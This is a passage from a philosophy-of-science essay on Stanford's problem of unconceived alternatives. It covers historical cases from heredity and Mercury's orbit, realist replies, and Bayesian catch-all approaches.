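The difficulty is that the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries did think of the missing option in time. In 1889 he proposed that the nucleus of every cell contains all of the organism's hereditary units, most of them inactive. Weismann knew de Vries's work when he published the fullest version of his theory in 1892. So even if he had failed to consider this option a few years earlier, by then he was choosing his theory over a rival he knew about.

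The experimental evidence also changed quickly. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell formed half an embryo, which fit Weismann's theory. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook apart the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could grow into a complete, smaller larva. That is hard to explain if the first division has already separated the material for different parts. Like Darwin after the rabbit experiments, Weismann kept his theory and changed an assumption, proposing that some cells carry a reserve of complete germ-plasm.

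### Mercury's orbit

Three theories of heredity from one generation of biologists are limited evidence for a claim about science in general. A very different case comes from physics, where the theory scientists had failed to consider can be checked against a number.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly shifts around the Sun. Relative to the stars, it moves about 575 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the known planets could not explain all of the movement. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

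Astronomers considered several explanations for the excess. Le Verrier worked out that Venus would produce it if it were about a tenth heavier than he had assumed, but a heavier Venus would disturb the Earth's orbit too much. He preferred an unseen planet, Vulcan, or a group of small bodies, closer to the Sun than Mercury. A few observers thought they had seen Vulcan, but nobody could confirm it. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the excess to clouds of dust near the Sun, and many astronomers found this acceptable.

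Others were prepared to change the law of gravity. Newton's force weakens as the square of the distance, and in 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that the exponent might not be exactly 2. If the force weakens as the distance to the power 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury makes about 415 circuits a century, and 43 arcseconds is 0.000208 radians, so

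δ ≈ 0.000208 / (415 × π) ≈ 0.00000016

An exponent of 2.00000016 therefore gives the right answer for Mercury. But the same law has to hold for the Moon, which orbits the Earth about 1,340 times a century. The point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth would advance by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's detailed calculations of the Moon's motion in the early 1900s ruled out.

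In Einstein's general relativity there is no unseen matter and no adjusted exponent. Mass curves spacetime, and a planet moving freely through curved spacetime traces an ellipse that turns slightly on each circuit. The angle in radians is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the length of the ellipse) and e a measure of how elongated the ellipse is. For Mercury this gives 0.0000005 radians, or about a tenth of an arcsecond, on each circuit. Over 415 circuits it comes to 43 arcseconds.

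Einstein obtained this result in November 1915. Newcomb's generation could have done the same calculation if they had had the formula, because they knew the value of every quantity in it well enough. Hall had to choose his exponent to fit Mercury, whereas nothing in Einstein's formula can be adjusted. In that sense the evidence of 1882 supported general relativity better than it supported any theory on the astronomers' list.

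Curved spacetime was not on the list. The mathematician William Clifford had speculated in the 1870s that matter might consist of variations in the curvature of space, but he derived no law of planetary motion from this. Einstein began to work with curved spacetime in 1912, and his 1913 calculation with Michele Besso, using an earlier version of general relativity, gave only 18 arcseconds.

General relativity was certainly unconceived in 1882, but it is harder to say that it was a serious possibility then, as Stanford's sense of an unconceived alternative requires. Astronomers had no reason to think that the speed of light limits all motion, or that space and time form a single geometry. Magnus's objection about relativity in 1785 has less force here, though, because by 1882 astronomers had measured a discrepancy that the theory would have removed. An astronomer who heard of the theory might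 have thought it bizarre and still wanted to know why it gave the right number.

The Mercury case also differs from the heredity cases because astronomers knew something was wrong, while Darwin had no such warning in 1868. But they could infer from the discrepancy only that their list was incomplete or that they had misjudged something on it, and most kept looking for more matter near the Sun.

### How to tell a missed idea from a rejected one

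A historian can't establish that a scientist never thought of an idea by failing to find it in print, because people drop ideas without mentioning them. Private notes and letters help, but the most useful evidence is usually an argument that would obviously fail if the missing idea were considered, such as Weismann's choice between two possibilities. Bewilderment when somebody else presents the idea also suggests that the scientist hadn't thought of it. By contrast, an explicit objection to the idea or an experiment designed to exclude it shows that the scientist had. Darwin's papers contain evidence of both kinds, which is why the date matters so much in his case.

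Whether an idea counts as unconceived also depends largely on how the historian describes it. In 1826 the physician James Prichard argued that offspring do not inherit acquired characters. In 1849 the anatomist Richard Owen divided the cells of the developing germ into those that change greatly to form the body and those that change little and form the reproductive organs. If ideas like these count as common-cause theories, biologists had conceived of one well before Darwin published pangenesis in 1868. If a common-cause theory has to include genes made of DNA, nobody had conceived of it by then, but nobody had evidence for it either.

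Stanford's argument needs an intermediate theory, definite enough to compete with pangenesis and general enough for the evidence of 1868 to support it. Galton's stirp meets that requirement rather well. Galton said that his paper was largely based on Darwin's own arguments and considerations, so it needed little new evidence. It also appeared only seven years after pangenesis, which weakens the case as evidence that such gaps last a long time. Weismann's idea had a similar history, since he acknowledged that Gustav Jäger had anticipated him in 1878, and Moritz Nussbaum and August Rauber in 1880.

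### Did the old evidence support the rival?

Darwin and Galton disagreed about what the evidence was. The facts Darwin wanted to explain included the inherited effects of use and disuse. They also included the case of a famous mare that had once had a foal by a quagga, a striped relative of the zebra, and whose later foals by other males seemed to show the quagga's influence. Pangenesis could explain such cases, which were hard to explain if the body had no effect on the hereditary material. If we accept all the facts Darwin did, the strict common-cause theory was less well supported than pangenesis.

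Galton disputed the facts, or at least the usual interpretation of them. He argued that when thick-fleeced sheep move to the tropics and have lambs with less wool, the climate may have acted on the germs in the skin and those in the reproductive organs at the same time. Charles Brown-Séquard had produced fits in guinea pigs by operating on their spinal cords and found that their young sometimes had fits too. Galton suspected that the young were imitating their parents, though he admitted that he might have misunderstood the experiment. For any cases he couldn't explain in these ways, he kept a weak form of pangenesis as a supplement. With that addition, his theory could account for everything that Darwin's could, but it required an extra assumption.

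Chakravartty (2007), though a realist, accepts in *What you don't know can't hurt you* that later theories generally fit the old evidence. He also thinks it would be foolish to deny that scientists typically fail to think of the theories their successors accept.

But theories of heredity could fit the evidence rather easily, because Darwin could give his gemmules, and Galton his germs, whatever powers the facts seemed to require. According to Novick and Scholl, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan complained in 1919 that such theories can account for anything if the theorist may give the particles "any and all the attributes" he wants. If Morgan was right, the missed rival and the accepted theory were equally well supported mainly because neither had much support. A realist who defends only theories with precise and surprising successes can reasonably say that pangenesis was never one of them.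 She can't say this about Newton's mechanics, so Mercury is the more troubling example for her, even though curved spacetime was a less natural idea in its day than the stirp.

### Did biologists believe these theories?

Novick and Scholl mainly object that Stanford's cases are evidence about individual theorists, while biologists in general did not accept pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that pangenesis grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed what Darwin had assumed without evidence, including the existence of gemmules, their affinities and their power to multiply. Darwin called this the best critique he had seen. Arend Hagedoorn wrote in 1911 that Weismann's theory "certainly fits the facts", but complained that its living particles had been invented for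 that purpose.

Novick and Scholl say that these critics shared a standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause" ideal. It requires a scientist to show that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect, using evidence other than how well it would explain that effect. They argue that 20th-century genetics increasingly met this standard. One of their examples is Calvin Bridges' work on fruit flies. A white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father normally have red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red eyes. Bridges found under the microscope that the exceptional daughters had received both X chromosomes from their mother. The eggs that produced exceptions had the same parentage as the others and differed only in where the X came from, so he could attribute the difference in eye colour to that chromosome without ranking every theory of heredity.

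The same caution appears in the long argument over DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA from one type of bacterium could permanently change another type, but many biologists suspected that a trace of protein was responsible. Avery's group and later researchers purified the DNA until it contained no more than 0.02% protein, and it still changed the bacteria. Even so, the biologist Daniel Mazia warned in 1952 that he and his colleagues were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives". Novick and Scholl accept that there may still have been alternatives nobody had thought of, but by then these were mostly possible contaminants, which experimenters know how to look for.

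This is a good reply to the claim that biologists as a community believed pangenesis because they could think of nothing better. But it doesn't show that they thought of the right explanation, a common-cause theory. Lewes and Delpino had high standards and didn't believe pangenesis because they saw that Darwin had not proved his case, but nothing in their criticisms, as Novick and Scholl report them, amounts to a common-cause theory.

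## The realist reply: what survives when theories are replaced

Realists can accept that Darwin missed a better theory of heredity and that nobody in 1882 had thought of curved spacetime. Many of them answer that a missed rival is a problem only if it contradicts something we had good reason to believe. If a new theory keeps the parts of the old one that made it successful, anyone who believed only those parts was right. Selective realism is the view that we should believe only certain claims of a successful theory, chosen on some principle. Realists were already using this view against Laudan's list of discarded theories, and Chakravartty argues that it answers Stanford equally well.

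### What Maxwell's theory kept of Fresnel's

The best-known example is the change from Fresnel's ether theory of light to Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. When light strikes glass, some of it reflects and the rest passes through. In the early 1820s Fresnel worked out how much reflects. Suppose the light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r. The reflected share depends on the direction in which the light vibrates:

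- across the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays: sin²(i − r) / sin²(i + r)
- within that plane: tan²(i − r) / tan²(i + r)

For ordinary glass and an angle i of 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the shares are 9.2% and 0.8%. Reflected light therefore vibrates mostly in one direction, which is why polarising sunglasses can remove most of the glare from a wet road.

Fresnel derived these equations from assumptions about how an elastic ether moves at the surface of the glass. In 1875 Hendrik Lorentz derived the same equations from Maxwell's theory, using how electric and magnetic fields must match at the surface. Physicists later gave up the ether and kept the equations. The philosopher John Worrall used this case to defend structural realism, the view that a theory's mathematical structure is the part we should expect to last. Chakravartty adds that people could have expected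 these equations in particular to last because physicists could use them to control the intensity and direction of light.

But the example may help realists less than they think. The equations relate angles and brightnesses, which anyone can measure, so an instrumentalist could have relied on them too. Realists need a surviving claim about something unobservable, and Chakravartty's other example, the electron, is better for this. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had such different theories of the electron that it is hard to say whether they believed in the same thing. But they all believed in negative charge and could use it, for instance to bend a beam of electrons with an electric field. Chakravartty concludes that realists should believe primarily in well-confirmed properties and only secondarily in the entities that are supposed to have them.

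### Stanford's answer: a Pyrrhic victory won with hindsight

Stanford calls successes of this kind Pyrrhic. If "electron" has always referred to the same thing, even when physicists were badly wrong about what electrons are, then we may be just as wrong about them today. As Ruhmkorff explains the argument, this means we cannot trust the relevant parts of current science. Chakravartty replies that knowledge of unobservable properties and their relations is substantial. That seems right about charge, but Stanford's complaint is stronger where the only surviving claim is that something produces the effect.

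Stanford also objects that realists identify the lasting parts of a theory only after they know what lasted. Kitcher distinguished a theory's "working posits" from its mere presuppositions, and Stathis Psillos offered a more detailed test, but Stanford argues that neither gives scientists a rule they can use in advance. Even Maxwell was confident about the ether, which physicists later abandoned. Chakravartty finds these criticisms rather convincing and adds that, because science is unfinished, even a realist who looks back can't say which of the surviving parts will last.

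Chakravartty does offer a criterion, though, that scientists can apply before they know what will happen to a theory. If they know enough about the causal role of a property to manipulate things with it in highly systematic ways, they should expect claims about that property to survive. He also treats belief as a matter of degree, so weaker causal knowledge justifies less confidence. He points out that Darwin's, Galton's and Weismann's theories do badly on this test, and that no sophisticated realist would have been especially committed to them.

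The criterion is harder to apply in advance than it looks. A chemist of the 1770s could reliably turn the ash of a metal back into metal by heating it with charcoal, and he believed this moved phlogiston from the charcoal into the ash. We now say the charcoal removed oxygen from the ash. A realist can reply that the chemist manipulated only charcoal and ash, and merely inferred the phlogiston. The distinction is sensible, but the chemist would have needed a way to draw it at the time.

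### Causal knowledge and the neutrino

*Expanding Our Grasp* (Egg 2016) claims that realism is immune to Stanford's argument if it covers only things we have causal knowledge of. Egg says that Chakravartty introduced this strategy without working out the details, which Egg tries to supply. One of his cases is Jean Perrin's work on atoms. He has also written about the neutrino, which illustrates well the difference between explaining something and detecting its cause.

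When a nucleus emits an electron in radioactive decay, some energy seems to disappear. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, carries it away. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not conserved in such decays. These were the two proposed explanations at the time, and physicists might easily have missed a third. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported detecting neutrinos next to a nuclear reactor. Their detector recorded one burst of gamma rays when a neutrino turned a proton into a neutron and a positron, and another a few millionths of a second later when a cadmium nucleus absorbed the neutron. They recorded only a few of these pairs of bursts an hour, but there were more when the reactor was running than when it was off.

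Cowan and Reines still had to rule out other causes, such as cosmic rays and stray neutrons, so their conclusion relied partly on eliminative inference. But any explanation they had missed would have had to involve something that comes from a running reactor, passes through heavy shielding and turns protons into neutrons and positrons. Such an explanation would agree with most of what they claimed. Physicists have since found that neutrinos have mass, contrary to what their standard theory assumed, but they still accept that the 1956 experiment detected neutrinos.

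"Immune" is probably too strong a word, but causal evidence of this kind makes a damaging surprise much less likely where experimenters can intervene. They can't manipulate the early universe or rerun the origin of life, and Stanford always aimed his argument at theories about subjects this remote. Since Stanford accepts some claims about unobservable things, Chakravartty suggests that his own realism and Stanford's instrumentalism may be quite close.

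### Do the past failures show that rivals remain?

Other replies question whether our present theories have serious rivals at all. Ruhmkorff supports Forber and Godfrey-Smith's point about scientific communities by noting that the community corrected every failure that Stanford mentions, and did so fairly quickly by historical standards. Godfrey-Smith, whose paper has "the glass half full" in its title, bases his optimism on a symmetry. Any body of evidence may be compatible with several theories, but for any theories we have actually thought of, there is usually further evidence that could distinguish them.

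Stanford answers that even a larger community with more time can't be expected to finish the search, because the serious possibilities seem to have no definite limit.

Ruhmkorff replies that this answer depends on how many serious rivals there are, and that Stanford's history is evidence only about how good scientists are at noticing them. Suppose the evidence about heredity allowed four serious theories: Darwin's, Galton's, Weismann's and modern genetics. Biologists would have missed a serious rival three times and would now have the right theory. If the evidence allowed 400 serious theories, the record so far would be the same, but biologists would probably still be wrong. If serious rivals are scarce, each past failure brings scientists closer to the truth by eliminating one of the few wrong theories.

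He also thinks the three heredity cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The theories were successive attempts to explain the same phenomena, so at most one theory in the series could still look true today. In his view, this reduces the effective sample to one.

Ruhmkorff considers an investor who manages 1,000 portfolios, of which 999 succeed and one fails. We can reasonably trust her without knowing which one will fail, because we know she is reliable. But nobody has shown that scientists are comparably reliable at finding all the serious alternatives to a theory. Ruhmkorff accepts that realists therefore still need a reason to think scientists haven't missed any.

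Michael Devitt looks for that reason in improved scientific methods. In a passage Muntean quotes, he says we have been "getting better and better at learning about the unobservable world". Stanford agrees that scientists now test theories better, but argues that professional training, peer review and large projects have made them more conservative, and so worse at thinking of fundamentally new theories.

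### Dellsén's count of theories without rivals

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, wants an answer that does not assume that successful theories have fewer rivals, because Stanford denies exactly that. He asks when the failure to find a rival is a good sign that none exists. Take some group of theories. Let p be the share of them that have no serious, equally well-supported rival. Among the theories that do have such a rival, let s be the share for which scientists have found one. Then, for a theory with no known rival,

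P(no rival exists) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9. Out of 100 theories, 20 have no serious rival and 80 do. Scientists find rivals to 72 of the 80 and miss the other 8. That leaves 28 theories with no known rival, of which 20, or about 71%, have none. So even if most theories have serious rivals, most of those without a known rival may have none, provided scientists are good at finding rivals.

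Dellsén does not estimate s for real theories. He argues that it is higher when a field is easy to think about, scientists are open to alternatives, the scientific community is large and well trained, and the theory has been around for a long time. Fresnel's theory was less than 40 years old when Maxwell presented a rival in 1855, whereas the photon theory of light dates from 1905. Pangenesis, the stirp and the germ-plasm were all proposed and replaced within about three decades. Biologists have accepted some form of Mendelian genetics for at least a century, and there are far more biologists now than in Darwin's day. So the past failures are a poor guide to theories like these.

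This weakens Stanford's induction, as Dellsén intends, but it does not show that the photon theory probably has no rival. If p is 0.2, a theory with no known rival is more than 50% likely to have none only if s is above 0.75. We can infer from a comparison with 1855 that s has probably risen, but not whether it is now above 0.75.

Newton's mechanics is the obvious exception, since a fairly large community had accepted it for a very long time. Dellsén replies that high sensitivity (his name for s) is no guarantee, and that such cases seem to be rare. But few theories had lasted as long as Newton's by 1900, so even one exception among them could still mean a high failure rate.

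### What makes an alternative relevant

Dellsén deliberately defines a serious rival rather vaguely, as a theory that working scientists would regard as a genuine alternative and not a sceptical fantasy. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) objects that Stanford's argument needs a definition of a relevant alternative. The paper considers three definitions and argues that no simple one leaves the argument as strong as it first appears.

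One definition counts an alternative as relevant if it has some real chance of being true, regardless of what anyone believes. If wolves have moved into a city, "a wolf made this track" is a relevant alternative to "a dog made it", even for someone who has never considered that wolves might live there. But by the standards of current science, phlogiston never had any chance of existing. In any series of theories about one subject, then, the only relevant alternative that scientists missed is the one we now accept, and we hardly need historical evidence to know that people once hadn't thought of it. Letting today's scientists judge what was plausible in the past has the same problem.

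This objection seems less damaging than the paper suggests. Even one missed theory in each field is worrying if it was the true one and scientists went without it for generations. But as Ruhmkorff's argument implies, that history gives us little reason to think scientists are still missing one.

The remaining definition counts a theory as relevant if scientists of the time would have found it plausible, had someone proposed it. This suits Stanford's purpose best, but it requires him to know how people would have reacted to ideas they never encountered. Physicists in the 18th century would probably have dismissed the quantum theory of light, because they lacked the background assumptions that connect it to anything they had observed. Stanford can add those assumptions to the missed theory, but the physicists might then have rejected the combination as contrived. If he also adds the later evidence,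 the argument becomes trivial, since even Descartes' demon would be plausible if we had evidence of it.

A workable definition would be that an alternative is relevant if scientists of the time would have thought it probable enough to be worth testing, given a full explanation of it and of any extra assumptions that their own evidence supported. The quantum theory of light fails this test for the 18th century, and general relativity is doubtful for 1882. Galton's stirp, which relied largely on Darwin's own arguments, fairly clearly passes for 1868. So Stanford keeps some of his cases, but he has to argue for each one instead of just listing pairs of old and new theories.

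### Thinning the jungle

Muntean argues that scientists can sometimes rule out rivals they have never thought of, because when they expect two theories to be unified, evidence about one restricts the possible alternatives to the other. After Maxwell identified light with electromagnetic waves, a new theory of electricity had to fit what was known about light as well as the electrical evidence. For instance, Maxwell calculated from electrical measurements that the waves in his theory should travel at about 311,000 kilometres a second, and Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 315,000. Fizeau's measurement now counted against any theory of electricity that implied a very different speed, including theories nobody had yet proposed.

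Muntean admits that this works only for the mildest kind of unconceived alternative, where scientists already have the right concepts but haven't combined them correctly. It does not apply to conceptual revolutions that require new terms or properties, which he says are more common in the history of science. Curved spacetime would be one such revolution, so the argument does little to address cases like Mercury's orbit.

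Stanford's book contains an answer to this approach. He warns that the assumptions scientists use to narrow down the possibilities often result from a failure to think of alternatives. For example, Muntean notes that Maxwell could identify the ether of optics with the ether of electromagnetism, as well as identifying light waves with electromagnetic waves. A physicist who required future theories to include a shared ether would have ruled out the physics we now accept. Unification is a safe way to narrow the possibilities only to the extent that evidence supports it, but Muntean's argument is meant to cover unifications that scientists merely hope for.

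### Does the argument refute itself?

Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, applies Stanford's induction to philosophers. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their theories that other philosophers later raised. Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure is what matters, and almost two centuries later Robert Nozick raised objections. Alan Turing proposed a conversational test for machine intelligence in 1950, and in 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show what was wrong with it. Present philosophers are presumably missing serious objections too, so we should not believe their theories. Mizrahi argues that if Stanford's induction is good, so is this one, and we should not believe antirealism about science, because it is also a philosophical theory.

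An antirealist might answer that antirealism is an empirical claim about science, not a philosophical theory. Mizrahi replies that it would then be a scientific theory, which by Stanford's own argument we should not believe. But in the version of the new induction that Mizrahi himself uses, we should withhold belief from scientific theories only *insofar as they result from eliminative inference*. Stanford reached his conclusion by generalising from historical cases, not by ruling out every other account of science, and his argument doesn't apply to ordinary generalisation.

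The comparison between science and philosophy is also looser than Mizrahi suggests. He equates a missed objection with a missed rival, because an equally well-supported rival is a serious objection to a theory. But a serious objection need not be an equally well-supported rival, and it may have a good answer. For example, some philosophers still defend the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which Quine undermined, according to Mizrahi's table. Stanford can point to later theories that whole scientific communities accepted, whereas philosophers seldom reach that kind of agreement.

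Some of Mizrahi's examples are weak. He lists the "third man" argument against Plato's theory of Forms, but one of his sources for it is Plato's own *Parmenides*, so Plato did think of it, at least eventually. Mizrahi also criticises Laudan for picking theories to suit his conclusion, but doesn't show that his own list is any more representative.

Still, philosophers do miss objections, so Stanford should be less than certain of his conclusion. Realists should be less than certain of theirs too, because realism is also a philosophical theory. Mizrahi says that his argument can't be used against realists, because they reject Stanford's induction. But the evidence that philosophers miss objections comes from the history of philosophy and doesn't depend on Stanford's work. Someone who took that evidence seriously would suspend judgement about both positions, which would not restore confidence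 in scientific theories.

Of these critics, only Chakravartty and Egg accept that serious rivals probably exist but deny that they matter, because they expect the best-supported claims to survive. Devitt, Dellsén and Muntean argue in different ways that such rivals are less likely than Stanford thinks, at least for some present theories. Forber, Godfrey-Smith and Ruhmkorff deny only that Stanford has shown that rivals exist, and the complaint about relevance also concerns his evidence. Mizrahi's argument would apply whether or not rivals exist. None of these critics shows that any particular theory has no serious rival, so a realist who wants to believe a whole theory still has to say how much probability to leave for theories nobody has proposed.

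## The Bayesian reply: a share of probability for theories nobody has proposed

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree, so they can respond to the possibility of a missing theory by lowering the probability of the accepted theory rather than abandoning it. They usually do this by reserving some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true.

There is a reason to do this even for someone whom Stanford's history leaves unmoved. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. A scientist who gives the catch-all a prior of zero can never come to suspect that her list is missing something, whatever she observes. The statistician Dennis Lindley's "Cromwell's rule" guards against this by keeping priors of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. (Oliver Cromwell had begged the Scottish church to think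 it possible that it was mistaken.)

### Adding "none of the above" to the calculation

Suppose there are two listed theories, A and B, and call the catch-all C. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | E) = P(A) P(E | A) / [P(A) P(E | A) + P(B) P(E | B) + P(C) P(E | C)]

Only the last term is new. Calculating it requires the prior probability that no theory on the list is true and the probability of the evidence if none is.

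To see how much these numbers matter, suppose A and B have equal priors, and the evidence has a probability of 0.02 if A is true and 0.001 if B is. Without a catch-all, A's posterior probability is 0.02 / 0.021, or about 95%. Reserving a prior of 0.2 for the catch-all leaves 0.4 each for A and B. Multiplying prior by likelihood then gives 0.008 for A and 0.0004 for B. The catch-all's product is 0.2 times whatever likelihood we give it.

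| Likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all | Theory A | Theory B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1% | 83% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 96% |

Theory A is 20 times as probable as B in every row, but A's probability could be almost anything between 4% and 95%. Reserving a fifth of the prior probability for a catch-all of unlisted theories makes no difference if we also assume that no unlisted theory could have produced the evidence. A's probability stays above 50% only if the catch-all's likelihood is below 0.038, a little less than twice A's own likelihood.

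So the likelihood matters at least as much as the size of the reserve, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Vague hypotheses are not always a problem. "This coin is biased" doesn't give three heads in a row any particular probability, but we can list the possible biases, say how plausible each one is, and take the average. Doing the same for the catch-all would mean calculating

P(E | C) = P(T₁ | C) P(E | T₁) + P(T₂ | C) P(E | T₂) + …

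where T₁, T₂ and so on are the unlisted theories. Anyone who could write down T₁ would already have put it on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, define the catch-all as the set of all probability assignments to the possible evidence that no known theory produces. Some of these make the observed evidence certain and others make it impossible, so the definition by itself doesn't narrow the range.

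A theory can lack a likelihood even after somebody has thought of it. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (Hogg, 2009) discusses the idea that matter in the universe is distributed like a fractal, with no average density however large a region we look at. The astrophysicist David Hogg thinks the observations are against this, but he points out that nobody has solved the equations of general relativity for such a universe, so the idea makes no quantitative predictions. He says it would therefore not be a scientific contender even if the evidence against an average density became quite strong. For a Bayesian, a half-developed theory of this kind stays inside the catch-all until somebody can calculate its predictions.

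A missing theory has more room to overtake the listed theories when all of them predict the evidence badly. In the original example, A predicted the evidence poorly and only did well compared with B. Suppose instead that A had given the evidence a probability of 0.9 and B had given it 0.045. The ratio is still 20 to 1, and without a catch-all A still gets 95%. With a reserve of 0.2, A now keeps at least 62%, even if the unlisted theories made the evidence certain.

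Detailed evidence is improbable on almost any theory. A fair coin has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of producing any particular sequence of 100 heads and tails, but nobody concludes from an ordinary-looking sequence that the coin was rigged. A low likelihood is therefore a warning only if some reasonably plausible theory might have made the evidence much more probable, and we need some idea of what the unlisted theories are like to judge that.

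### Living without the missing number

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of his account of scientific inference in 1970. He wanted scientists to be free to choose their own priors within limits that kept them open-minded, and the catch-all was one way of staying open to theories nobody had proposed. As Wenmackers and Romeijn report, he suggested giving numerical priors to the explicit hypotheses and none to the catch-all. This avoids inventing a number, but it leaves the explicit hypotheses without definite probabilities, because those depend on how much probability the catch-all takes up.

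Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that working out the catch-all's likelihood was hopeless, because it would require us to predict the future course of science. He proposed that scientists should only compare known theories with each other, since the ratio between the probabilities of two known theories doesn't depend on the catch-all. In the example, A is 20 times as probable as B. This ratio is enough for deciding which of the two theories to work on, but it doesn't show that A is probably true, which is what a realist wants to say. Anyone who has to decide whether something is safe enough to try, including the designer of an AI guardrail, also needs more than a ratio.

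Salmon's retreat comes close to granting Stanford's point about belief while keeping the Bayesian method. Hogg grants it openly. He writes that Bayesian inference can find the true hypothesis only if the original set contained every possibility, and that no investigator ever has such a set, so scientists should give up realism and look for useful models. He compares scientists to the engineers who compress data from a spacecraft. The sender and receiver agree on a model of the data, and the sender transmits only the corrections. A better model makes the message shorter, but neither has to ask whether the model is true.

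Hogg is nevertheless certain that the universe is expanding. He says this theory has never had a serious alternative, which is slightly overstated, since Fritz Zwicky proposed in 1929 that light from distant galaxies reddens because it loses energy on the way. His better argument is that any improved theory would adjust or complete the idea of expansion, as Einstein's theory of gravity did with Newton's. Selective realists say much the same about Fresnel's equations. This argument is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to abandon realism, and Hogg admits that he doesn't know which side the comparison with Newton supports.

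### When somebody does propose a new theory

Comparing known theories leaves open what should happen when someone proposes a new one. In his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, John Earman considered the idea that scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's prior for the new theory and leave the priors of the older theories unchanged. In the example, suppose somebody proposes theory D, which receives half of the catch-all's prior of 0.2 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that we had guessed a likelihood of 0.02 for the catch-all, and keep that guess for what remains of it.

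| | Prior before | Posterior before | Prior after | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.4 | 65% | 0.4 | 20% |
| Theory B | 0.4 | 3% | 0.4 | 1% |
| Theory D | not listed | none | 0.1 | 74% |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 32% | 0.1 | 5% |

Theory A has lost most of its probability even though its prior hasn't changed. D showed that our guess about the catch-all's likelihood was wrong. Half of the catch-all gave the evidence a probability of 0.3 and the other half gave it 0.02, so the average likelihood was 0.16. Someone who had used 0.16 from the beginning would have given A 20%, and her opinion of A wouldn't have changed when somebody proposed D. So an accepted theory that loses support to a new rival had too much support before, which is Stanford's complaint in Bayesian terms.

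Earman was not satisfied with shaving off. If the reserve starts at 0.2 and each new theory gets half of what is left, the tenth theory has a prior of only 0.0002, so a theory proposed late may have little chance however good it is. He also thought that shaving off did not adequately describe conceptual revolutions, which change what counts as a possibility. After a revolution, scientists may have to reconsider all their priors, and if they do, they can't use Bayes' rule to get from the old probabilities to the new ones.

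Wenmackers and Romeijn try to repair the method by never giving the reserve a value. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant kitchen for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, the kitchen is now more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful.

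But five positives out of five would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. If they are, five positives are certain. With equal priors, contamination is then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Equal priors are generous to contamination, but even if she gives it a prior of only 1% and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, its posterior probability is still about 98%.

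Standard Bayesianism has no step for her second thought, because it requires her to list every hypothesis at the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a rule for such moments. Most of the time the inspector uses what they call the silent approach, treating all her probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list and saying nothing about the catch-all. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she switches to a vocal approach, in which letters stand for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood. She decides what prior the new hypothesis should have had, works out how well it predicts the evidence she already has, and scales down the probabilities of the older hypotheses, keeping their ratios the same.

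Since the reserve has no definite size, it can't run out, which answers Earman's worry about late-arriving theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest thinking of the catch-all's prior as very close to one, and closer the humbler we are. That would leave all the known theories together with hardly any prior probability, a view perhaps as pessimistic as Stanford's. They acknowledge that their method tells people what to believe only on the temporary supposition that the true theory is among those under consideration. They also leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their model. In the example, that decision came mainly from the inspector's suspicion of her test strips, which no rule required.

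If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian's list, her predictions will, under fairly general conditions, come to agree with it as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn loses this guarantee, because people can keep proposing false hypotheses made to fit the data already in. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, for example, somebody may propose that fate had fixed exactly that sequence and that every later toss will be heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of about one in a million, while the new hypothesis gives it a probability of one. Unless the new hypothesis has a tiny prior, it ends up much more probable than the fair-coin hypothesis. The next tail refutes it, but by then somebody can propose another hypothesis that fits all the tosses so far.

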